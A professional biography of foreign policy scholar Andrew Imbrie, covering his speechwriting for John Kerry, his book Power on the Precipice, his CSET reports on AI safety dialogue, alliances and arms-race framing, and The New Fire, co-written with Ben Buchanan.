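# Andrew Imbrie: a professional biography

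## Education, the Senate and speechwriting for John Kerry

Andrew Imbrie is an American foreign policy scholar who wrote speeches for John Kerry, the US secretary of state from 2013 to 2017, and later turned to the international politics of artificial intelligence. He is now Associate Professor of the Practice at Georgetown University in Washington, where he holds the Gracias Chair in Security and Emerging Technology. His first book, *Power on the Precipice* (2020), grew out of his work for Kerry and is about American decline. His second, *The New Fire* (2022), written with Ben Buchanan, is about AI. His Georgetown directory entry is headed *William Imbrie*, but its text and both books use the name Andrew.

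### Upbringing and education

Imbrie, the son of a US Foreign Service officer, has lived in Amman, Paris, London, Brussels, Rome and Washington, according to *Dr. Andrew Imbrie*, a biography from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He told the careers podcast Time4Coffee how living in Europe had shaped his view of foreign policy. In his review *Power on the Precipice*, the former ambassador John Campbell (2021) found the same influence in Imbrie's first book, and wrote that growing up abroad taught Imbrie early to see Americans as foreigners see them.

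Imbrie earned a BA in the humanities from Connecticut College in 2006. He then earned an MA from Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service and a PhD in international relations, also from Georgetown. Official profiles do not date the Georgetown degrees, so it is unclear how far his doctorate overlapped with his time in government.

### The Senate Foreign Relations Committee

Before he joined the State Department, Imbrie was a professional staff member on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The committee examines treaties before the full Senate votes on them, holds hearings on nominees for ambassador and senior State Department posts, and drafts foreign policy legislation. Senators sit on several committees and cannot follow every subject, so staff do much of the detailed work. Each party has its own staff.

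A professional staff member usually covers a region or a group of subjects. Klein, for example, was the committee's lead staff person on US development aid and on international climate and energy policy, according to SID-US's *Josh Klein*. Policy analysts support these staff members. One analyst advised the chairman on events in Europe and Central Asia and drafted briefs, reports, legislation and op-eds in the chairman's name, according to the National Endowment for Democracy's *Cate Sadler*. A good part of committee work is therefore writing for somebody else to sign or speak, which is useful training for a speechwriter.

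Imbrie's own duties are harder to establish. His literary agency, Aevitas Creative, credits him with "senior speechwriting and policy positions" at the Senate and the State Department. That suggests he was already writing speeches on Capitol Hill, although the phrase covers both employers. Kerry chaired the committee from 2009 until he became secretary of state in February 2013, and at least one aide moved with him. The Cairo Review's *Perry Cammack* lists Cammack as working for Kerry on the committee until 2012 and on the Policy Planning Staff from 2013. Imbrie's published biographies give no dates for his Senate job and do not name the senator he worked for, so they do not confirm that he took the same route.

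### Writing for the secretary of state

From 2013 to 2017 Imbrie served on the Policy Planning Staff, the State Department office that advises the secretary on long-term strategy. George Marshall created it in 1947, with the diplomat George Kennan as its first director. Its members are also supposed to question the recommendations of the department's bureaus, which make up most of the department and manage regional relations and programs from day to day.

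Kerry's speechwriters also worked in this office. The arrangement makes sense because a secretary's speech often commits the department to a position or reveals that it has not yet settled on one, and the speechwriter has to find out which. Campbell judged that Imbrie's years in Policy Planning and his work for Kerry influenced his later thinking perhaps more than his academic training did, because they gave him an insider's view of the trade-offs leaders face.

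Aevitas Creative describes Imbrie as the lead author of more than 300 Kerry speeches. Time4Coffee gives the same figure and calls him their "primary author". Both texts promote or introduce him, neither names any speeches, and the number may well come from Imbrie himself. It is still believable, because 300 speeches in four years is about three every two weeks, a heavy but possible load if the count includes short remarks at receptions and ceremonies as well as major addresses. A "lead author" could also have had help, and Imbrie told Time4Coffee how much he had enjoyed working in a team of writers. According to Aevitas Creative, the State Department twice gave him its Meritorious Honor Award.

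Imbrie discussed speechwriting in October 2019 on The Europe Desk (2019), a podcast from Georgetown's BMW Center for German and European Studies. CSET's *Making the words sing* (2019) quotes him as saying that "speechwriting isn't just mimicking someone's words." The writer also has to capture how the speaker approaches an issue. A writer can learn a politician's favorite phrases and cadences from transcripts in a week or two, but it takes longer to learn which considerations the politician will raise first, what he will concede to an opponent, and which arguments he would never make. A draft that gets these wrong will sound false however good the imitation is. Kerry, for example, advocated seeing other people as they see themselves, according to Campbell.

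In the same interview Imbrie referred to *The Righteous Mind*, a 2012 book by the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Haidt argues that people mostly reach moral judgments by intuition and look for reasons afterwards, and that liberals and conservatives draw on partly different sets of moral intuitions. If Haidt is right, a sound argument will persuade few listeners who aren't intuitively drawn to its conclusion, so a speechwriter has to think about their intuitions before making the argument.

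When he spoke with Time4Coffee, he focused more on how people get into the job and survive it. He said people can enter through Congress, the private sector, philanthropies or any level of government, and can study any field, although a graduate degree and some earlier work experience help in foreign policy. He stressed kindness, and also discussed how to recover after hearing that a draft isn't good enough and how much a person can accomplish by letting someone else take the credit.

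### Carnegie and the Center for a New American Security

Kerry left office in January 2017. That March he became the first "visiting distinguished statesman" at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank in Washington (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). Its president was William Burns, who had been Kerry's deputy at the State Department. Kerry was to work on conflict resolution and environmental challenges, according to VOA's *Former Secretary of State Kerry Joins Carnegie Endowment*.

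Imbrie also went to Carnegie, where he was both a senior adviser to Kerry and a fellow with his own research. Aevitas Creative lists his subjects as great powers in decline, US policy toward Europe and Russia, and national security decision-making. The first became the subject of his book.

Imbrie was in the 2018 class of the Shawn Brimley Next Generation National Security Leaders Fellowship, a Center for a New American Security program for people earlier in their careers. By October 2019 he was a senior fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where he worked on AI and taught a course on foreign policy speechwriting.

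### *Power on the Precipice*

Yale University Press published Imbrie's *Power on the Precipice: The Six Choices America Faces in a Turbulent World* on September 8, 2020, eight weeks before Joe Biden defeated Donald Trump in the presidential election. Avril Haines, a former deputy national security advisor, joined Imbrie for the launch that morning. The Carnegie Endowment held its own event on the book the next day, *The Path Forward* (2020), with Burns and the foreign policy scholars Mira Rapp-Hooper and Ashley Tellis. Biden later made Haines director of national intelligence and Burns director of the CIA. Kerry endorsed the book on its cover.

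The book rests on a distinction between absolute and relative decline. A country in absolute decline is getting weaker or poorer, while one in relative decline has a shrinking share of world power because others are growing faster, even if its own economy expands every year. Imbrie asks how the United States can minimize absolute decline and manage relative decline well. He rejects the usual views that America is either sure to stay dominant or bound to fall. He calls the present a "post-dominant world", in which China, Russia and other authoritarian states try to change the international system to their own advantage. The open question about the United States, in words from Kirkus Reviews' *Power on the Precipice*, is "whether it will fall into decline because of internal dysfunction".

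Imbrie draws partly on history. He compares six great powers in trouble, from the Ottoman Empire in the seventeenth century to the Soviet Union in the twentieth, and asks which policy decisions changed the speed or character of their decline. Campbell notes that Imbrie uses Spain, Habsburg Austria and the Ottoman Empire as examples of powers that declined and then recovered, and Britain as an example of a managed handover, to the United States. Imbrie also sorts leaders into builders, managers and neglectors. Campbell took this to imply that the United States of 2020 was in the neglector stage.

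All of this depends on being able to tell whether a country is declining, and Imbrie was cautious about that at the launch. He compared power to the weather, which is familiar to everyone but can't be measured on a single scale. According to CSET, he recommended looking at trends rather than snapshots, the institutions that convert power into influence, intangibles such as social cohesion and national morale, and the particular situation. He said a state may be powerful globally but still badly placed in the South China Sea.

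### The six choices

Each choice has its own chapter, and Barnes & Noble's table of contents for *Power on the Precipice* lists them as pairs: core or periphery, butter or guns, allies or autonomy, persuasion or coercion, people power or pinstripe rule, open or closed. According to Campbell, each of these chapters starts with a story about one person and ends with lessons.

"Core or periphery" is about distinguishing vital interests from secondary ones. Imbrie argues that American leaders failed to do this in Afghanistan and Iraq, and so entered unwinnable wars over peripheral matters, with immense losses. His example of those losses is a young lieutenant who lost both legs in Afghanistan.

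A country has to choose between butter and guns because, as Imbrie said at the launch, national resources are limited while a great power's aspirations are potentially unlimited. He leans toward butter, by which he means investing in research, education and infrastructure, the sources of future productivity, ahead of more military hardware or a larger force. The chapter tells the story of an immigrant who came from India as a child and now works at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon office that funds high-risk research. Imbrie uses the story to introduce the decline of American innovation. It also shows that the two kinds of spending overlap, since the defense budget has funded some of the research he wants more of.

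Imbrie firmly favors allies over autonomy, arguing that allies multiply American power and that going it alone reduces both power and security. He also discusses the America First movement, which opposed US entry into the Second World War and attracted both respectable figures, such as future Yale president Kingman Brewster, and the Ku Klux Klan. He argues for early diplomacy in "Persuasion or coercion", using past negotiations to contain North Korea's nuclear program as his main example.

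"People power or pinstripe rule" concerns corruption, but two reviewers describe it differently. Campbell describes a chapter about elite corruption as a cause of insurrection, with Afghanistan as the main case. Frank Hoffman of the National Defense University, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Power on the Precipice*, stresses the influence of money in American politics and thinks Imbrie's treatment of corruption as a major challenge may startle American readers. The two accounts are compatible if Imbrie means that corruption can weaken both a client state and its patron.

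The last choice is whether to keep an open international order or let it give way to what Imbrie calls "competing spheres of control by regional hegemons", with authoritarian government and state-run trade. He wants to keep the open order and reform it.

He closes by advising the United States to "consolidate, adapt, and compete". The parts of this advice fit together. The country would spend less on peripheral wars, put the savings into productivity at home, and rely on allies and diplomacy for influence it can no longer gain by force alone. In this view, decline is avoidable because most of its causes are decisions that Americans can change.

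### Objections

Hoffman liked the book and thought its strategy a "viable candidate" for a new administration, but he doubted that all the choices are real alternatives. He pointed out that diplomacy works alongside military force and that every society buys some guns and some butter. Imbrie would probably accept this, since he also looks for a balance between guns and butter. The pairs are more useful for deciding where to put additional money or presidential attention than as either-or choices.

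Hoffman's main complaint is that Imbrie leaves out American values. He thinks the book should have included a separate choice about whether the United States should actively spread its ideals or set an example and leave others to follow it. The omission may be less complete than Hoffman suggests. Kirkus Reviews describes the choice about America's role in the world as one about promoting democracy, and the chapter on corruption defends accountable institutions. Imbrie's skepticism about force in peripheral places also rules out the most aggressive way of exporting ideals. But readers have to put these answers together themselves, and the answers leave a large middle ground unaddressed, including how hard to press a friendly autocrat and what to sacrifice in doing so.

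Hoffman's second complaint concerns restraint, a school of strategy whose supporters want fewer alliance commitments, far fewer US forces abroad and more caution about going to war. Imbrie's final chapter discusses it alongside isolationism, primacy and "deep engagement", which Hoffman describes as Imbrie's name for liberal internationalism. Hoffman found the description of restraint fair but the evaluation much too brief. He quotes Imbrie's reply that an America that pulls back "risks ceding the ground to authoritarian rivals" and invites instability later. Hoffman doesn't defend restraint himself, because he considers it a reactive strategy that offers little guidance on how to advance American interests. He seems right, though, that the argument needed more room. Restrainers share Imbrie's view of Afghanistan and Iraq, and many would welcome his spending priorities. Their real disagreement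 with him is over whether alliances and forward commitments prevent wars or drag the country into them, and settling it would take more than one sentence about ceding ground.

China is the harder problem. An open order needs rules that its members accept, Hoffman writes, and Imbrie does not explain how such an order can succeed while a closed China exploits Western openness, intellectual property and capital markets. He comes closest to an answer in the book's conclusion, where he wants the United States to join with allies, set the rules of international conduct and "deftly exploit the inefficiencies in rival models of authoritarian governance". But he does not say what happens to a very large economy that profits from the rules without keeping them, whether the members should shut it out of some markets, or how much openness they would lose by doing so. The problem starts with the first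 choice, where Imbrie's core consists of states with democratic government and the rule of law. China is politically outside that core, but no sensible strategy could treat it as peripheral, and Imbrie admits that it "presents an enigma" on his scheme.

Hoffman would have added a choice between leading, shaping and following, since Imbrie's case for alliances assumes that Washington will be in charge of them. Many observers had just watched the United States fail to lead during the pandemic. Imbrie believes it can still lead if it adapts and competes more wisely.

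Campbell likes the book but finds ideas and religion missing from it. He would have liked to read about the Inquisition and Spain's decline, or about the role of radical Islam in the Afghan struggle against corruption. He also points out that Britain gave up first place to a country whose elites shared British high culture and had often married into the British elite, and whose forces had fought beside British forces in two world wars. Nuclear weapons let Britain remain a great power of a sort, and the Commonwealth disguised the loss of empire. The British also had talented politicians and a highly professional diplomatic service. Hardly any of that would apply to a shift of power from Washington to Beijing. The British case is therefore good evidence that a country can manage relative decline, but weaker evidence that the United States could do it by making the right policy choices. Campbell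 doubts that the hollowed-out State Department Imbrie describes has the diplomatic skill to do it.

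## Moving into AI policy at CSET

By the time *Power on the Precipice* came out, Imbrie had spent about a year working on AI. His new employer, CSET, is a research organization within Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. It studies how new technologies affect security and provides nonpartisan analysis to policymakers. According to CSET, it opened in January 2019 and planned to focus on AI and advanced computing for its first two years. Imbrie was a senior fellow there by October 2019.

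His official profiles do not explain why he turned to AI, but one of his first articles at CSET suggests what interested him about it. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Bureaucratic Politics*, published in War on the Rocks, he discussed a complaint by the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, that the department's real difficulty was adopting inventions. Imbrie compared AI with atomic weapons and missiles, which had set the armed services against each other during the Cold War. Their turf battles wasted time and money and made command and control more dangerous. He expected AI to revive these disputes over who does what. Imbrie, a former State Department speechwriter, did not need to be a computer scientist to see this problem. Most of his later work at CSET was also about how governments deal with AI and with each other.

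He also advised the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), a temporary body created by Congress. The profiles from CSET and Georgetown University mention this role in the same words, without dates or duties. In its 2021 final report, NSCAI argued that the United States could not counter authoritarian rivals alone and that like-minded countries had to work together. Imbrie had written much the same in 2020, but so had many other people in Washington, which makes the resemblance weak evidence that he influenced the report.

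### Talking to rivals about AI safety

Imbrie wrote his first major CSET brief with Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military. *Elsa B. Kania on Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition* (Gady, 2020) describes her as an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security. In the brief, published in December 2019, they asked which AI safety measures might be feasible and useful for the United States, China and Russia to take together while competing in most other areas.

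Their main fear was that a military would rush an unreliable system into service to get ahead of a rival. A machine learning system can behave unpredictably in conditions its developers did not test, and an enemy can corrupt its data or exploit its quirks. Opposing systems could also interact in ways neither side expected and escalate a crisis against both sides' wishes. The brief is a policy argument based on past dealings between rivals and contains no new data.

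They recommended agreeing on definitions first. Chinese discussions of AI safety cover effects on social stability as well as technical reliability, so negotiators could accept the same phrase and mean different things by it. After that, experts could translate and review each other's published research. *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (Gupta, 2020), a summary of the brief, gives the joint American-Soviet Apollo-Soyuz spaceflight as a precedent for scientific work between adversaries. Countries could also develop common methods for testing military AI, for example to measure how well a system distinguishes military from civilian targets.

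Much of this would start in Track 2 dialogues, where nobody represents a government, or in Track 1.5 dialogues, which mix officials and outside experts. People can say things there that they couldn't say in a formal negotiation. If the talks went well, governments could add the subject to their existing dialogues on nuclear and cyber issues.

Imbrie and Kania repeated the argument for a wider audience in a January 2020 Defense One article, which CSET reprinted as *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*. They opened with Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia hoped to field by 2027, and asked the reader to imagine one straying into another country's waters. They also cited permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The United States developed these locks during the Cold War and offered to share them, and Imbrie and Kania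 thought rivals might one day do the same with failsafe mechanisms for AI.

Imbrie and Kania conceded that helping China or Russia make AI more reliable could let them field military systems sooner and make those systems more effective. To limit this risk, they said the talks should start with subjects that reveal little, require reciprocity, guard against espionage and undergo regular review. They also wanted American participants to raise the use of facial recognition against Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

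These precautions limit the risks of cooperation but do not show that its benefits outweigh them. That depends on how much each military cares about reliability before it deploys a weapon, which Imbrie and Kania left for later research. If a military would field a faulty system anyway, helping to fix the faults makes accidents less likely without speeding up deployment much, but if the faults are holding it back, the same help brings the weapon into service. The nuclear locks were an easier case because a lock doesn't make a warhead more accurate or destructive, whereas good testing methods can improve almost everything about an AI system.

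Later work has narrowed the problem somewhat. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) judges that cooperation is less risky on nontechnical subjects, such as risk management frameworks or the thresholds at which a system's behavior should cause alarm. One exchange of the sort Imbrie and Kania wanted has also taken place. In December 2024, American, Chinese, Indian and European experts finished a white paper on testing military AI after nearly two years of Track 2 discussions, according to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). The white paper shows that experts from rival countries can agree on testing practices, but it came out of an academic dialogue and does not bind any military.

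### The case for allies

Two months after the brief on rivals, Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues (2020) published *Agile Alliances*, a longer report on how the United States could work with allies to steer AI toward liberal democratic values and resist its use for censorship and surveillance. They considered 38 countries and jurisdictions that had a defense agreement or strategic partnership with the United States and had published or announced a national AI strategy. They scored these partners on capability, such as research output and numbers of AI experts, and on compatibility with American interests and values. For each proposal, they picked the six best partners using between five and fifteen of their 84 metrics, with different weights.

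The report makes ten proposals under the headings "defend", "network" and "project":

- To defend themselves, allies would stop leaks of sensitive technology, coordinate their screening of foreign investments and exploit chokepoints in the supply of computer chips.
- As a network, they would pool non-sensitive data, invest in machine learning that preserves privacy, make their military software work together, fund joint research and exchange skilled people.
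- To project influence, they would set international standards for AI and help developing countries build open and secure digital infrastructure.

The chip proposal aimed to keep China dependent on imported AI chips. A country that cannot make advanced chips must keep buying them, which gives the sellers leverage. *An Alliance-Centered Approach to AI*, a short CSET memo that Imbrie wrote with Ryan Fedasiuk, therefore recommends restricting China's access to chipmaking equipment.

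Imbrie and his coauthors also surveyed officials from allied governments. Fifteen replied, from eleven countries and the European Union, and twelve said their side considered the United States a reliable partner on AI. On average, they rated the United States 7.3 out of 10 for its commitment to responsible use of AI, compared with 7.9 for their own governments and 3.8 for China. The sample was small, and officials answering an American think tank have some reason to be polite. The three who expressed doubts represented Germany, France and the EU. Their doubts matter for the plan because Germany is among the six best partners for eight of the ten proposals, and France for six. The partner scores were a better measure of what these countries could contribute than of whether they would follow Washington's lead.

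Some of the metrics are also doubtful. The report counts Chinese students in each allied country to estimate where technology might leak to China. It calls such measures crude and acknowledges that few Chinese students knowingly take part in industrial espionage.

A bloc of democracies could make it harder to cooperate with China on the dangers that Imbrie and Kania had described. Some surveyed officials already complained that the American desire to "win" against China was an obstacle to working with the United States. Imbrie and his colleagues replied that countries compete and cooperate at the same time. The United States competes with its allies for talent and industry, and it still has to work with China and Russia on AI safety, strategic stability and crisis management. They suggested that American, Chinese and European experts define shared standards for robust AI, and that countries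 begin with low-stakes projects such as joint summaries of safety research.

This answer works if Beijing is willing to discuss the subjects separately. Facing coordinated controls on chip equipment, it may see little reason to discuss how it tests its weapons, or may demand relief from the controls in return. The report does not explain how to handle that bargain. It lists allied partners and suitable forums for each of its ten proposals, but covers cooperation with China in only a few paragraphs of the chapter on trade-offs.

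The alliances have since become less dependable. In *Allies and partners*, an Atlantic Council brief, Scott and Pan (2026) still call for coalitions on AI but describe decades-old alliances as fraying.

Imbrie returned to one of the ten proposals in Foreign Affairs, where he and several coauthors argued for privacy-enhancing technologies, which are methods for learning from data without exposing the people it describes. For example, hospitals in different countries could train a shared model while each keeps its patient records on its own computers. The idea fits the argument for alliances because it would let democracies combine their data without adopting the surveillance they object to.

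### How common was "arms race" language?

Imbrie's briefs on rivals and allies both assume that how leaders talk about AI matters. Officials who believe they are in an arms race may neglect safety and refuse to cooperate, which makes a race more likely. Imbrie and the CSET researchers James Dunham, Rebecca Gelles and Catherine Aiken tried to measure how common arms-race language was.

Their first study, CSET's *Mainframes*, came out in August 2020 and covered more than 4,000 English-language articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019. The team looked for what they called the competition frame, any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors. The actors could be companies as well as countries, so "battle for talent" counted along with "arms race" and "Sputnik moment". The team also noted whether each article used the frame to explain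 the world, used it to urge a change, or criticized it.

The number of articles with the frame grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. The team took the falling share as a sign that reporting on AI had become more varied. Most of the articles used the frame to explain, but some people used it to urge action. The Americans who did so most often came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department. Those abroad came mostly from the French and Russian governments.

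In *Contending Frames* (May 2021), Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues extended the search to 7.9 million articles from 325 news sources. Of those articles, 125,567 mentioned AI. They compared the competition frame with three others: "killer robots", about weapons that choose their own targets; "world without work", about AI replacing human labor; and "economic gold rush", about AI creating enormous wealth.

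| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year of highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

Competition was the most common of the four frames and about as frequent in 2020 as the other three together. But only 2.6 percent of the AI articles used any of them. Imbrie and his coauthors concluded that policymakers could still influence the public discussion, and advised them to monitor these narratives and respond to legitimate worries about safety. They also warned that if competition became the dominant story in the general press, it could undermine work on global standards and testing.

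The counts are rough. The search picked up words such as "competition" or "strategic advantage" within 20 characters of a mention of AI, and about 30 percent of the competition hits came from three press release services. A company's boast about its product could therefore count the same as a general warning about China. The team also checked a sample of 250 articles for any the search had missed and found six. If that rate held for all the articles without a detected frame, the search missed nearly as many framed articles as it found. The database also left out the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post. Even a perfect count would measure only what newspapers say. *Mainframes* asks whether the great powers are in an AI arms race, and newspaper language cannot settle that, because militaries can race quietly or boast about programs that barely exist.

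McInerney (2024), in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, found that talk of a US-China AI arms race had become increasingly prominent over the previous five years. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the idea became a US strategy of slowing China by restricting chips, and CSET was among the organizations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Imbrie was one of many researchers at CSET, and he had warned against the arms race story. But he had also recommended using chip chokepoints against China, and an official could easily adopt that advice while ignoring the warning.

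### China and Russia

China and Russia declared 2020 and 2021 years of cooperation in science and technology, with AI as one of the priorities. In *Headline or Trend Line?*, which CSET published in August 2021, Margarita Konaev, Imbrie and four colleagues used joint research papers and private investment to assess how much the two countries were actually collaborating on AI.

CSET found that Chinese and Russian researchers co-wrote 296 English-language AI papers between 2010 and 2019. That was about 2 percent of Russia's AI papers and less than 0.1 percent of China's. The yearly number grew fourteenfold over the decade, but from a very low base. American and Chinese researchers co-wrote nearly 129 times as many papers over the same period.

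The investment figures were also small. Between 2016 and 2019 the two countries made 12 AI deals with disclosed values, worth $879 million in total, and most of the money went from Russia to China. The brief describes an upward trend, but this depends heavily on the choice of years, because one or two large deals can create a trend when there are so few. Investment rose from $182 million in 2016 to $517 million in 2017, then fell to $100 million in 2018 and $80 million in 2019. No investment was disclosed for 2020, but the total for January 2021 alone was more than $300 million.

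Konaev, Imbrie and their colleagues concluded that the partnership was growing but fell well short of what the two governments advertised. They offered their figures as indicators that analysts could keep tracking, but cautioned that they covered only part of the relationship. Published papers and private deals would reveal little about secret military work, for example. Breaking Defense (2021) reported the study alongside a warning about China and Russia from the head of US Strategic Command, and quoted the study's statement that American observers were watching with "increasing concern, if not alarm".

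Cooperation between China and Russia has grown since the study. CFR's *China-Russia Relations* (2025) describes the two countries as strengthening their work on AI, and RSIS (2025) reports that their officials discussed the military use of AI in February 2024.

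## The New Fire and the collaboration with Ben Buchanan

While at CSET, Imbrie and his colleague Ben Buchanan wrote *The New Fire: War, Peace, and Democracy in the Age of AI*, which MIT Press published in March 2022, almost nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Unlike Imbrie's CSET reports, which were for officials, the book is for general readers, and it explains the technology before the politics.

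### Ben Buchanan

Buchanan came to AI from cybersecurity. He studied at Georgetown and then, as a Marshall Scholar, earned a PhD at King's College London, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan*. His first book, *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), describes how a government may break into another's networks only to get early warning of an attack, but the other government can't tell this from preparation for one. In *The Hacker and the State* (2020), he treated hacking as an everyday tool of statecraft, better suited to espionage and sabotage than to making threats. He became a professor at Georgetown and directed CSET's CyberAI Project.

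Ben Buchanan started looking into AI around 2015 because it raised bigger questions than hacking did, he said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025. By the summer of 2020 he was arguing in Foreign Affairs that Washington should worry less about data and more about computing power. He joined the Biden White House in 2021 and was one of a small group there that pushed for the October 2022 limits on selling advanced chips to China. He was the White House special adviser for AI from June 2023 to January 2025, according to Legal Tech News' *Former White House Special Adviser* (2025).

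Buchanan is now the Dmitri Alperovitch Assistant Professor at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan*. He told ChinaTalk that he also advises Anthropic and other AI and cybersecurity companies. In May 2026, he and Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser, published a New York Times op-ed recommending tighter chip controls and mandatory safety audits of the most advanced models, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

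The two men's published biographies and interviews do not explain how they came to write together or who drafted which chapters. The emphasis on computing power and the chapter on hacking may have come from Buchanan, whose earlier work reflected those interests, and the argument for shared norms among democracies from Imbrie, who was writing reports on alliances. This is only a guess, since they were colleagues at the same research center and could easily have picked up each other's ideas. They finished the book before either entered government.

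### Why fire

In *Forget robots taking jobs, these researchers compare AI to fire*, a summary of their book that Fast Company ran in July 2022, Buchanan and Imbrie liken AI to fire and call the common comparison with electricity "far too rosy". According to the IET's *Book review*, they object that people have had a couple of centuries to work out what electricity is and how to use it safely, but haven't done that for AI. Fire leaves more outcomes open, since it can warm a house if managed well, burn it down if handled carelessly, or be used by an army as a weapon.

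The contrast slightly understates the dangers of electricity, which also killed people and started fires in its early years. The two differ largely because one technology is young and the other mature. But most readers think of electricity as it is today, so the choice of comparison affects how much danger they expect.

Buchanan and Imbrie also chose fire because it accelerates. A wildfire burns more each second than the last, and they saw the same pattern in AI, where growth in data, algorithms and computing power was producing ever faster gains. A fire also dies down when it runs out of fuel, and Imbrie came close to this point when the Italian edition appeared in 2024. In Bocconi University's *Humans Lead the 'AI Triad'*, he called metaphors "imperfect devices" and mentioned a debate about whether more data and computing power were starting to bring smaller returns.

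### Data, algorithms and computing power

The book's first three chapters each cover one of these sources of progress. Data matters because a machine learning system learns its rules from examples. In 2012 AlexNet, a program trained on more than a million labeled photographs, won an image recognition contest by a wide margin and drew many researchers to the method.

An algorithm is a series of steps that turns an input into an output. In *The New Fire*, Buchanan and Imbrie trace the idea back to Babylonian mathematicians, who had one procedure for multiplying and an inverse one for dividing. A better algorithm can learn more from the same data, or generate its own data, as a program does when it learns Go by playing itself. Computing power is the capacity to carry out the arithmetic this takes, and it comes from huge numbers of specialized chips working together.

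Data is easy to copy, and a new algorithm can spread around the world as soon as its inventors publish it, but only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. A government that wants to slow a rival can therefore do more by restricting chips than by restricting data or algorithms. This is the reasoning behind the chip restrictions that Imbrie had recommended at CSET and Buchanan later worked on in the White House.

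### Evangelists, warriors and Cassandras

Buchanan and Imbrie write that as the algorithms improved, AI stopped being mainly a matter for engineers. They divide the people who came to care about it into "evangelists", who want to use it for science and human welfare; "warriors", who want an advantage over rival countries; and "Cassandras", who expect it to fail or do harm.

The evangelists have a strong example in AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Drug developers need to know these shapes, and finding just one could take a doctoral student years. DeepMind began the work in 2016 and had the best automated system by 2018. Buchanan and Imbrie overstate the result when they say that by 2020 AlphaFold could solve the protein folding problem "entirely", because it predicts the final shape without showing how the protein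 folds into it. They expected DeepMind to publish more than 130 million structures by the end of 2022, and it published over 200 million that July.

The labels make the debate easy to follow, but hardly anyone fits just one. Imbrie told Bocconi University that the three views overlap and are all legitimate. A person can hope for new medicines and still worry about accidents, or work on military AI and want much more testing. "Cassandra" is also an odd name for people whose fears are still open to dispute, since the Cassandra of Greek myth made true prophecies that nobody believed.

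### Failure, weapons, hacking and lies

The chapter on failure comes before the chapters on deliberate misuse. Some systems absorb human bias from their data, as Amazon's did when it learned from past hiring decisions to mark down women's résumés. Others learn shortcuts. One system seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, but it relied on recognizing images from a hospital with sicker patients. This worked well in training but would be useless for diagnosing patients elsewhere. Another system looked for rulers in photographs of skin, because dermatologists tend to measure lesions they think are cancerous.

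People caught both of these errors before the systems went into use. Buchanan and Imbrie point out that nobody knows how many similar errors have gone unnoticed, and it is hard to check because the systems do not show how they reach their answers.

In their chapter on weapons, Buchanan and Imbrie write that military planners expect machines to fight faster than people can follow, so a side that waits for human approval may lose. This adds to the pressure to field unreliable systems, which Imbrie and Elsa Kania had warned about in 2019. Some strategists have suggested letting AI launch nuclear weapons.

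In his Cipher Brief review of *The New Fire*, Voorhees writes that the argument over autonomous weapons is mostly between Cassandras, who think the risks are unmanageable, and warriors, who think they can manage them. The warriors add that China has few moral objections and will gain an advantage if the United States holds back. Reviewing the book in Joint Force Quarterly, Ringquist (2024) notes that Buchanan and Imbrie assume autocracies will have fewer qualms about machines that kill. That may be true of drones, but it is less clear for nuclear weapons, since Xi Jinping agreed with Biden in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use them.

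AI can help hackers find software flaws, move through a network automatically and deceive the defenders. Hackers can also target the victim's own machine learning systems. Buchanan and Imbrie note that automation had already contributed to some of the most damaging cyberattacks in history, and that Russian hackers had built code that attacks power systems autonomously.

The chapter on lying covers propaganda and deepfakes. In a 2021 test, AI systems wrote messages that played on racial, religious and political divisions in the United States and changed some readers' opinions. Deepfakes could also lead people to stop believing real videos, because they know that any video might be fake.

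### Project Maven

One of the book's examples connects a technical advance to the book's main political question. After AlexNet, software could recognize objects in pictures well enough to be useful. The Pentagon had far more drone video than its analysts could watch, so in 2017 it started Project Maven to identify vehicles, people and buildings with software. Google worked on the project, but after thousands of its employees protested, it decided in 2018 not to renew the contract.

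Buchanan and Imbrie contrast this with China's policy of "civil-military fusion", under which the state can compel technology companies to serve the military. An American company can refuse to help its government, from which a warrior might conclude that autocracies will win. Buchanan and Imbrie see the independence of American inventors as an advantage too, because it is part of what makes a democracy innovative. They think Washington has to persuade companies to cooperate, which will be easier if engineers believe the military will use their work within acceptable limits.

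The strength of the Chinese advantage depends on whether Beijing gets what it wants from its companies. Buchanan now treats this as an open question, and told ChinaTalk that he would like to know how closely firms such as Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek work with the Chinese state. Maven continued after Google left. *Project Maven*, a 2026 book published by W. W. Norton and based on more than 200 interviews, follows the program as AI warfare "has become a reality".

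### Why democracies might win

The last two chapters are "Fear" and "Hope". The fear is that autocrats will use AI to watch and silence their own people, and will deploy weapons that democracies hesitate to build. Buchanan and Imbrie think this is "too fatalistic". They want democracies to agree on rules for AI use that protect civil liberties, bring AI into their militaries and intelligence agencies without giving up their values, and rely on their research and industry to steer the technology's development.

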